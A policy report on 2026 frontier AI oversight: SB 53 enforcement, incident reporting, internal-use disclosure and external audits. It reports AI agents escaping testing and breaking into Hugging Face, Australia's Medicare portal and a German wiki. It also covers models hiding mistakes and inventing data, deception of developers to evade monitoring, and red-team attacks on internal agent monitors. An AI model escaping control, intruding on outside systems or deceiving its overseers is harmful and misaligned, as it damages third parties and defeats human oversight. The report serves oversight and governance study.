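SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The first prominent allegation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, a level that none of its earlier models had reached. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

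Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company called the wording of its framework ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card, which said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that this model lacked such autonomy, but the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on stand-in tests. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

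OpenAI's defence is weaker on the wording. SB 53 lets companies amend their frameworks, so OpenAI could have corrected the sentence before the release. Instead, it explained in a system card what the sentence had meant. It is harder to judge whether the model needed the safeguards, because that depends on how well the stand-in tests measure autonomy. A court might also accept an honest reading of a badly written rule, which would make vague frameworks even more attractive to companies.

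The law firm O'Melveny notes that SB 53's $1 million limit applies to each violation. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta described plans to strengthen his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

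Bonta has since sued OpenAI over a different matter, its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. By the end of September, his office had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, which it announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the suit on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of both misleading and endangering the public. The state alleges that OpenAI gave assurances of strict control and constant oversight during experimental testing, yet ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims, but OpenAI has admitted that its monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used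 tools. The caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes.

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, brought a broader case that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties, and these plaintiffs are asking for a court order instead.

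### What a score leaves out

A company can earn a transparency point for disclosing a bad practice. Seven companies got credit for disclosing their risk thresholds, and the developer in the invented weapons test would get the same credit whether its limit was 50 per cent or 0.5 per cent. The developer could also mislead readers with a true statement. If it wrote "Our safeguards stopped 98.8 per cent of attempts", it would be leaving out that its own limit required 99.5 per cent, but a scorer looking for a published test result would still award the point.

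High scores can also reflect thorough documentation. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which often want documentation. It estimates that it spent about $10 million building the model it submitted, a small sum by the standards of frontier developers. Its 95 points are therefore a poor guide to how a company would handle an alarming result from a frontier model. Companies can even earn points for disclosing that they lack information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, if they name whoever has it.

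Wan and colleagues concede that earlier editions gave points for useless disclosures, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation", and they tightened several indicators in response. To get credit for a repeatable test, a company must now publish the code and prompts. They also accept that scores depend heavily on how much effort a company puts in. Their best defence is that this effort gives the public new facts. In 2024, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average.

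They are also sceptical of companies that cite security as a reason not to disclose information. Anthropic and Google have used that argument on other indicators, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that indicator. This is a fair reply to companies that refuse to disclose anything, but it does not address whether disclosures are accurate. The scorers check whether a company has made a statement, but verifying it requires someone with access to the company's records, such as an auditor.

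### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

The transparency index has led companies to publish more, at least for a year. Nobody has yet shown that publishing more made an AI developer behave more safely. Decades of disclosure laws in other industries have had mixed results.

Drinking water is one of the more encouraging cases. American water suppliers must report contaminants to their customers every year, and the larger ones must mail the report to each household. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the rule led the larger ones to cut their violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Most households cannot switch water companies, so the pressure probably came from complaints and embarrassment. This is relevant to AI because people cannot easily escape its effects on society either.

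Where the information appears can matter too. Since 2010, American mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their safety records in those reports, even though the records were already public on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared these companies' mines with others and found that safety citations and injuries both fell by more than a tenth. Investors and executives may never have looked at the website. A risk summary in an AI developer's annual report might likewise have more effect than the same words on page 200 of a system card.

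Later research has cast doubt on the most famous success attributed to disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the illness data and found the same fall in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, so cases would have dropped anyway. AI developers' safety records could mislead in the same way, since incidents may fall after a new law only because the previous year was unusually bad.

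Disclosure can also make things worse if companies can improve their numbers without improving safety. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, some surgeons and hospitals protected their records by avoiding very sick patients. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that sicker patients' outcomes got worse. An AI developer can protect its record more easily because it chooses its own tests. SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test, so a company could drop one that keeps producing embarrassing results.

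Companies' own measurements can overstate improvement, as pollution reporting shows. American factories have reported their toxic emissions publicly since the late 1980s, and the reported totals fell steeply. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, the air had not improved nearly as much as the companies' figures implied. Under SB 53, California receives developers' accounts of their tests on frontier models but no independent measurements to compare them with.

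## Reporting internal use and incidents to governments

California receives some risk reports that it does not publish. They cover how large developers use frontier models internally and incidents in which a model caused or threatened serious harm. New York and Illinois will collect similar reports from January 2027, and the European Union has its own versions of these reports.

### Why these reports stay confidential

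Secrecy is easiest to justify where publication would help someone do harm. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI agents could show an attacker where the monitoring is weak, and a future model might learn the same thing from it. Information about an unreleased model is also valuable to competitors. A company may still not understand an incident several days after discovering it, and will probably tell officials more in that period if its early account is kept confidential.

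Outsiders cannot compare a company's confidential account with what it tells the public. All three states exempt internal-use summaries and incident reports from public records requests. In the text of SB 53 held by AGORA, only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. California may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the forwarding clause does not cover the summaries. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets officials forward both reports and summaries.

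Singer and colleagues hope that confidential reports will supply evidence for later rules. The reports can do this only if the few officials who read them have the time and expertise to interpret them.

### Summaries of internal use

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. New York and Illinois have the same rule, except that the state must agree to any other schedule.

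None of the three laws specifies what a summary must contain. A summary that says only "We assessed the risk from internal use and judged it to be low" might be enough. The ban on misleading statements would cover a false summary, but not an accurate one that gives little detail. A company that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise, although it might be breaking its own safety framework.

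In Europe, the main document is the model report, which developers that follow the code of practice send to the AI Office. It must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including any role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Developers must submit the report by the time they put a model on the European market, so the AI Office learns little from it about how they use unreleased models. The main advantage of the American summaries is that they do not depend on a release.

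### What a useful report would contain

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the European code settles which facts about internal use developers should disclose. They propose a list of facts to disclose about any model that a company uses for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use, so they would miss a public chatbot that also had access to the company's training systems.

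| What to disclose | Benefit | Risk | Proposed compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: test scores, differences from public models, share of computing power | Outsiders can see how fast internal models are improving | Reveals strategy and may push competitors to speed up | Tell regulators first and publish later; give relative figures instead of raw ones |
| Usage: tasks, length of unsupervised work, share of changes that experts review | Officials can judge how far an accident might spread | Reveals working methods; light oversight looks bad | Publish a general description; give details to trusted outsiders |
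| Safety mitigations: monitoring, stress tests, results on misaligned behaviour | Experts can judge the protections and find weaknesses | Attackers may find the same weaknesses | Publish training methods; share details of safeguards through secure channels |
| Governance: forbidden uses, access, responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see whether anyone is managing the risk | May expose poor practice, or let a company excuse itself by citing a worse competitor | Publish a summary; keep outside reviews confidential |

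Companies already disclose some information about their internal use of AI. Anthropic has reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model were on average four times as productive, and that it set aside 24 hours for stress tests before wide internal use. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. The proposal would mostly turn scattered disclosures like these into regular answers to fixed questions.

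Its most useful distinction is between training methods and safeguards. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without helping anyone attack it, but describing its monitoring system may help people evade it. Outsiders still need to examine the monitoring. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic would want to fix before the public read about them.

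Confidentiality only partly protects companies from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that it can keep a bad practice out of the newspapers but cannot stop a regulator from objecting to it. This limit is hardly a defect, since officials read these reports to find such practices. A more serious worry is that companies will avoid examining their own conduct closely if they expect to have to disclose what they find.

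For companies that won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would put four questions first:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- What protections are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A specific summary of internal use might read like this (the company and figures are invented): "Our newest internal model wrote 64 per cent of the changes to our training code this quarter, up from 41 per cent. It is much better than our public model at finding software flaws. Engineers read one change in five. The model got past our monitor in 3 of 200 tests. We suspend any agent we catch trying to get past the monitor, and we have barred the model from editing it." An official could then ask who checks the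 other four changes in five, a question that would be hard to think of if the summary said only "We judged the risk to be low."

Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues to judge significance against the argument in the company's last safety case. Any change that invalidated the argument would call for a new report, and a large jump in ability would call for a longer one. If little had changed, the company could mostly reaffirm the old argument. Charnock and colleagues would also call for a report on any new use of a model for sensitive work, even if the company thought the old safety case covered it. However, such changes may be frequent, and staff may rush the reports.

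A list of questions cannot ensure accurate answers. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that others can later compare with events. That argument is stronger for published frameworks than for confidential summaries, which only officials can check in this way. Charnock and colleagues also point to a stronger check, METR's first assessment of internal-use risk across several companies. Four companies took part, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each let METR use the strongest models it had internally.

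### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
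4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody had yet been injured, the theft alone would not qualify. The second may require harm that meets the laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

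Only the fourth type of incident can warn the authorities before anyone is hurt, and it has the most conditions. The developer has to decide whether the model was deceptive, whether a test provoked the behaviour and whether catastrophic risk rose materially. A company that would rather not report could use any of these judgements to justify not doing so.

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident". It covers a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

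### Deadlines and recipients

| Law | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Learns enough for a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
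| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Learns that its model was involved | AI Office |

Under the European code, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's statute applies this deadline to danger that still lies ahead, so a fatal incident that is over falls under the 15-day rule. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) at one point instead describes the 24-hour deadline as covering incidents that involve death or serious injury.

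When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A company in California could investigate for weeks and argue that it had not yet "discovered" a critical incident, whereas in New York and Illinois the period starts once the company has good reason to believe that one occurred. None of the three states counts from the incident itself, so a company with poor monitoring has more time to report than one that notices quickly.

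A report can be very short. On the state forms, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but the laws don't require it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends going further, with standards for what an incident report should include and for what information developers should keep and give investigators on request. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of documents they publish, but has no similar rule for incident records.

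Members of the public can also file reports, so the victim of an attack could inform the state if the developer has not. Officials must review developers' reports, but they don't have to review those from the public.

Each state will publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's first annual report is due by January 2027, New York's in 2028 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may struggle to write anything informative without identifying the company involved.

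The states could also receive fewer reports, because each law lets developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead if the state designates one. In New York, developers would still have to send the state a copy of each federal report, as IRMI, an insurance industry publisher, explains. California has no such requirement. Illinois can accept a federal system only if it also requires independent audits.

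### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

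OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

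Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public on 23 September, US time. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

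On the facts disclosed so far, SB 53 probably did not require a report. Nobody died or was injured, nobody took model weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident requires a model to have deceived its own developer, but the published accounts describe an intrusion into someone else's system. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and would have led to the same result because they use the same definition.

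Whether European rules required OpenAI to report the breach is less clear. The breach does not fit easily into the AI Act's list of serious harms, but the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters meant to cover intrusions. OpenAI could argue that this breach was not serious, that it happened outside Europe and that it involved an internal agent without the safeguards of its public models.

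If the breach had qualified for reporting in all four jurisdictions and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, reports would have been due in New York and Illinois by 15 August, to the AI Office by 17 August and in California by 27 August. Each of those dates is at least two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and 12 August, because they would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach.

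Even a prompt report might not have reached Australia. The laws direct developers to report to their own regulators, not to the organisation whose system a model entered. The bodies to which California may forward a report do not include foreign governments. The internal-use summary would not have helped either, because it covers assessments of catastrophic risk, not individual events. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Australia now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

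A simpler trigger for reporting would be unauthorised access to any computer system outside the company. A developer can confirm such access without predicting a catastrophe. The developer could then have a fixed time to inform its regulator and the system's owner, through a contact who will read the message. Illinois already makes large developers name three contacts for officials to reach. Governments could give developers a similar list of contacts, so that the next warning does not go to a general inbox.

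The main objection is the number of reports. A company that runs billions of tests may find thousands of trivial intrusions, and an agency that received them all could miss an important one. Regulators could accept minor cases in a monthly batch and keep the short deadline for cases that involve government systems, private data or damage by the agent. Singer and colleagues consider how to sort incident reports one of the main choices California still has to make.

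### How OpenAI disclosed its incidents

The Medicare breach was one of a series of incidents, and in several cases someone other than OpenAI told the public first. Hugging Face announced in July that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. About a week later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, including one it had not yet released. It promised to discuss the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee after completing its review.

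By 28 July, the number of organisations involved had grown. An entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), lists four other platforms. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views. It labelled the case an "incident" without requiring deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so its definition is broader than the American legal one.

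On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and independent firms published their own reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report revealed that a monitoring tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June and that another team had seen warning signs a month earlier. These dates leave room for argument about whether a company "discovers" an incident at the first odd observation, at the alert or, in this case, on the day Hugging Face went public about the breach.

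Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the Office of Emergency Services, because any report would be confidential. Whether the law required a report depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much they increased catastrophic risk.

In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier that year. OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the takeover for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

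OpenAI said it had seen the wiki case as another example of misaligned behaviour, similar to those it had already published. It added that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it didn't look like a traditional security incident, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The legal definitions do leave out most of what happened in 2026, but a company does not need a standard to tell a website's owner that the company's own agents have taken over the site. OpenAI also announced that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", though the summary in MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) does not name them.

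OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September, along with six incident reports. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The six cases came from training or evaluation, and some involved models that hid mistakes or invented data. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally.

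Four more reports followed in October, on incidents involving financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

OpenAI's framework covers far more than the state laws do and, unlike them, has led to public reports. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI decides which cases to report, how to rate their severity and when to report them, and it could stop without breaking a reporting law. Other developers have published less about such incidents, perhaps because they had fewer or searched their records less thoroughly.

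## How an external audit works

In an external audit, an independent party uses non-public information to compare a developer's claims and practices with stated criteria. With access to the developer's records, an auditor could find out whether the company had few incidents or had not looked hard for them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist, although several organisations were already doing parts of it.

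### Audits, evaluations, red-team exercises and certificates

An external audit compares test results with what the company has claimed or promised. People often call any outside test of a model an audit, which gives some tests more credit than they deserve. An auditor may use both evaluations and red-team exercises. An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model helps with a request for a weapon. In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers and look for any way past a safeguard. They can prove that a weakness exists, but not that they have found every weakness. A certificate, which usually follows an audit, is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard.

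The nonprofit METR carried out several kinds of external review in the autumn of 2026, according to its list of its work. In September, it published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. In October, it reported on a red-team exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report, which is closer to an audit than the other two because the reviewers were checking a company's own conclusions. A certificate would require an accepted, detailed standard, which frontier AI does not have.

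METR has been wary of the word "audit". *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, said METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, however, count its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest level of their scale.

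### The steps of an audit

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical weapons test repairs its filter, releases the model and hires an auditor. The developer and the auditor first set the scope of the audit, which is the systems, risks and decisions the auditor will examine. In this case, the auditor might examine whether the company followed its safety framework on biological weapons when it released the model.

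Brundage and colleagues want auditors collectively to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A single audit can cover much less, but its report should list what the auditor left out and why, including anything the company refused to show. The auditor also needs the right to widen the scope. For example, an auditor who may examine only one model cannot investigate signs in a log that a second model runs without the first one's filter.

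The auditor then needs criteria for judging the company, which can come from the law, international standards, industry practice or the company's own promises. A numerical limit such as the invented company's 0.5 per cent is much easier to apply than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". The auditor should also write down the questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results, which scientists call pre-registration. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to choose a pass mark that the model happens to meet.

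Access to a model comes in three depths:

- With black-box access, the auditor sends requests to the system and reads its replies, much as a customer would.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the inner workings, such as part of what the model computes on the way to an answer.
- With white-box access, the auditor can examine everything, including the weights, and can modify the model to see how its behaviour changes.

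A black-box tester can see that a model refused a request, but may be unable to tell whether it would have refused outside a test. To assess the worst case, an auditor also needs a version of the model without safeguards, since safeguards can fail. Access to the company matters too, because meeting notes, incident reports and records of how the company used its computing power can reveal things that no test of the model would.

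Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, so an auditor may have to work at the company's offices or on a monitored laptop. Another option is a sealed computing environment, which stops the auditor from copying the model and the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one using OpenMined's PySyft software, but only with small systems that were not in public use.

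Once access is settled, the auditor gathers evidence. In the invented case, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests, read the 12 transcripts, try new attacks and check when managers approved the release. The auditor also has to confirm that the system under test is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test questions without consent. Auditors can plant distinctive text in the questions to help them detect later whether a model was trained on those questions.

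Before finishing, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company should be able to correct outdated details, such as a filter described as reading the last eight messages when engineers have since widened it to 40, but not change "broke its framework" to "has room for improvement". A record of each objection and the auditor's answer lets later readers tell corrections from pressure. METR gave the four participating developers a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a week ahead as notice, not for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy.

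The conclusion should answer the question in the scope, state how confident the auditor is and include any reservations. For example, an auditor might write, "The company tested the release version before approving it, and the result was within its limit. We did not examine its internal models." The full report adds any recommended fixes and explains the reasoning in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps.

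The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators should receive the full report, while the public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. If the company writes the summary, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to confirm that it is fair. Otherwise, the company could publish the first sentence of the conclusion above without the second.

### Four levels of assurance

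An auditor who spent three weeks with a chatbot and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they "found no evidence" of a problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
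| Access | Black-box, to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Grey-box, to key systems; samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | White-box, to all models; any system, process or decision | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites |
| Methods | Auditor's own tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Rerunning company tests, longer red-teaming, comparing policy with practice | Automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Surprise inspections, hardware checks, several independent teams |
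| What it can largely rule out | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs |
| What it can miss | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |
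| Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 | Possible now | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain; perhaps early 2027 | Uncertain; perhaps late 2027 |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose guesses, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

Audits change most between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors look mainly for mistakes. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company states without checking it, and an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. If either auditor reports finding no secret training runs, that is weak evidence that there were none, because the auditor had no good way to find them.

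An assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor, and that report would be more useful to a regulator than an AAL-1 report that found nothing wrong.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They intend AAL-4 for extreme cases, such as checking whether the United States and China were both keeping to an AI safety agreement. Calling even AAL-1 an "audit" may be generous, since some other professions would not accept so short and limited a check.

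METR's more recent work probably belongs above the lowest level. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". This work is much deeper than a few weeks of black-box testing, but well short of several years of continuous monitoring.

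### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An external audit can miss risks if it overlooks some of the developer's models. A developer runs many at once, including early versions, research models, special versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one, so an audit limited to ChatGPT could have been entirely accurate and still have missed the danger.

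A good audit can also go out of date when the company changes the configuration, meaning the instructions, filters, tools and memory around the model. Suppose an auditor approves a filter that reads the last 40 messages. A month later, an engineer reduces the number to eight to save money, and a weakness the filter had fixed returns. The model's name and weights have not changed, so a customer reading the audit report would have no reason to doubt it.

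Safe parts can become unsafe in combination. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack but still scan a network, write a short program and send a file. An agent that chains these tasks could do what the model refused to do in one step. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe. Testing each part alone would give the wrong answer in both cases.

An auditor may check the security of a company's public service but overlook the security of its stored model weights. A company can protect the service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring while leaving the weights poorly guarded. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and think there are probably more cases that the public does not know about.

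One proposal is to audit the whole company, examining its models, computing hardware and management together. Hardware records are a useful cross-check because a company that cannot account for a large share of its computing power may be hiding a training run or may not know what its own teams are doing.

Auditing a whole company takes longer and costs more, and small teams cannot do it alone. A narrow audit is still useful if the report states which version and settings the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to lapse when those conditions change. In the invented case, shortening the filter's window would suspend the approval until someone had tested the new setting.

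### What 300 clean tests can prove

Auditors often have to judge a claim about a rate. Suppose the invented company tells business customers that its repaired filter fails less than 1 per cent of the time. The auditor picks 300 requests at random from a large pool that the filter should stop, tests each one independently and sees no failures. This does not show that the filter never fails, because a filter that failed once in 1,000 attempts would still pass all 300 tests about three times in four.

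The auditor can, however, work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Call the true rate *p*. The filter passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

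*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent (0.99 per cent without the approximation). This result is just enough to support the company's claim, but it does not show that the company met the 0.5 per cent limit in its own framework. Showing that would take about 600 tests without a failure. One failure in the 300 tests would have raised the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

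The 95 per cent is how often the method works. If the filter's true failure rate were 1 per cent, about one auditor in 20 would still see no failures in 300 tests. It therefore matters who chooses which results to report. A company that ran ten batches of 300 tests on such a filter would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one batch with no failures to show the auditor.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote only ten requests and made 30 slightly reworded copies of each, all the copies of a given request might pass or fail together. In the worst case, the auditor would in effect have run only ten tests, and the upper bound would be about 26 per cent.

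Adaptive attackers, who learn from each failure, cause a bigger problem. Suppose the filter misses 0.2 per cent of the requests in the pool, and every request it misses is spread over more than 20 messages. A random sample of 300 requests would include none of these about 55 per cent of the time. But an attacker would try one approach after another until something worked, then reuse it, and from then on the filter may fail almost every time. The 1 per cent bound would still be correct for requests drawn at random from the pool, but it would not show how often this attacker succeeds. Auditors therefore need red-team exercises as well as random tests, and should report the two results separately.

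The inference also fails if the company changes the configuration, because the 300 tests apply only to the system that the auditor tested. Suppose the company later sends a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model whose filter fails 20 per cent of the time. Even if the original filter were perfect, the overall failure rate would be 2 per cent, twice what the company claims, and more tests of the original system would not detect it.

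### Confidentiality and redactions

Anthropic shows evaluators some evidence that it considers too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. The evaluators are supposed to study it in private and publish their conclusions and reasoning. Readers then need to know how much control Anthropic had over what they published.

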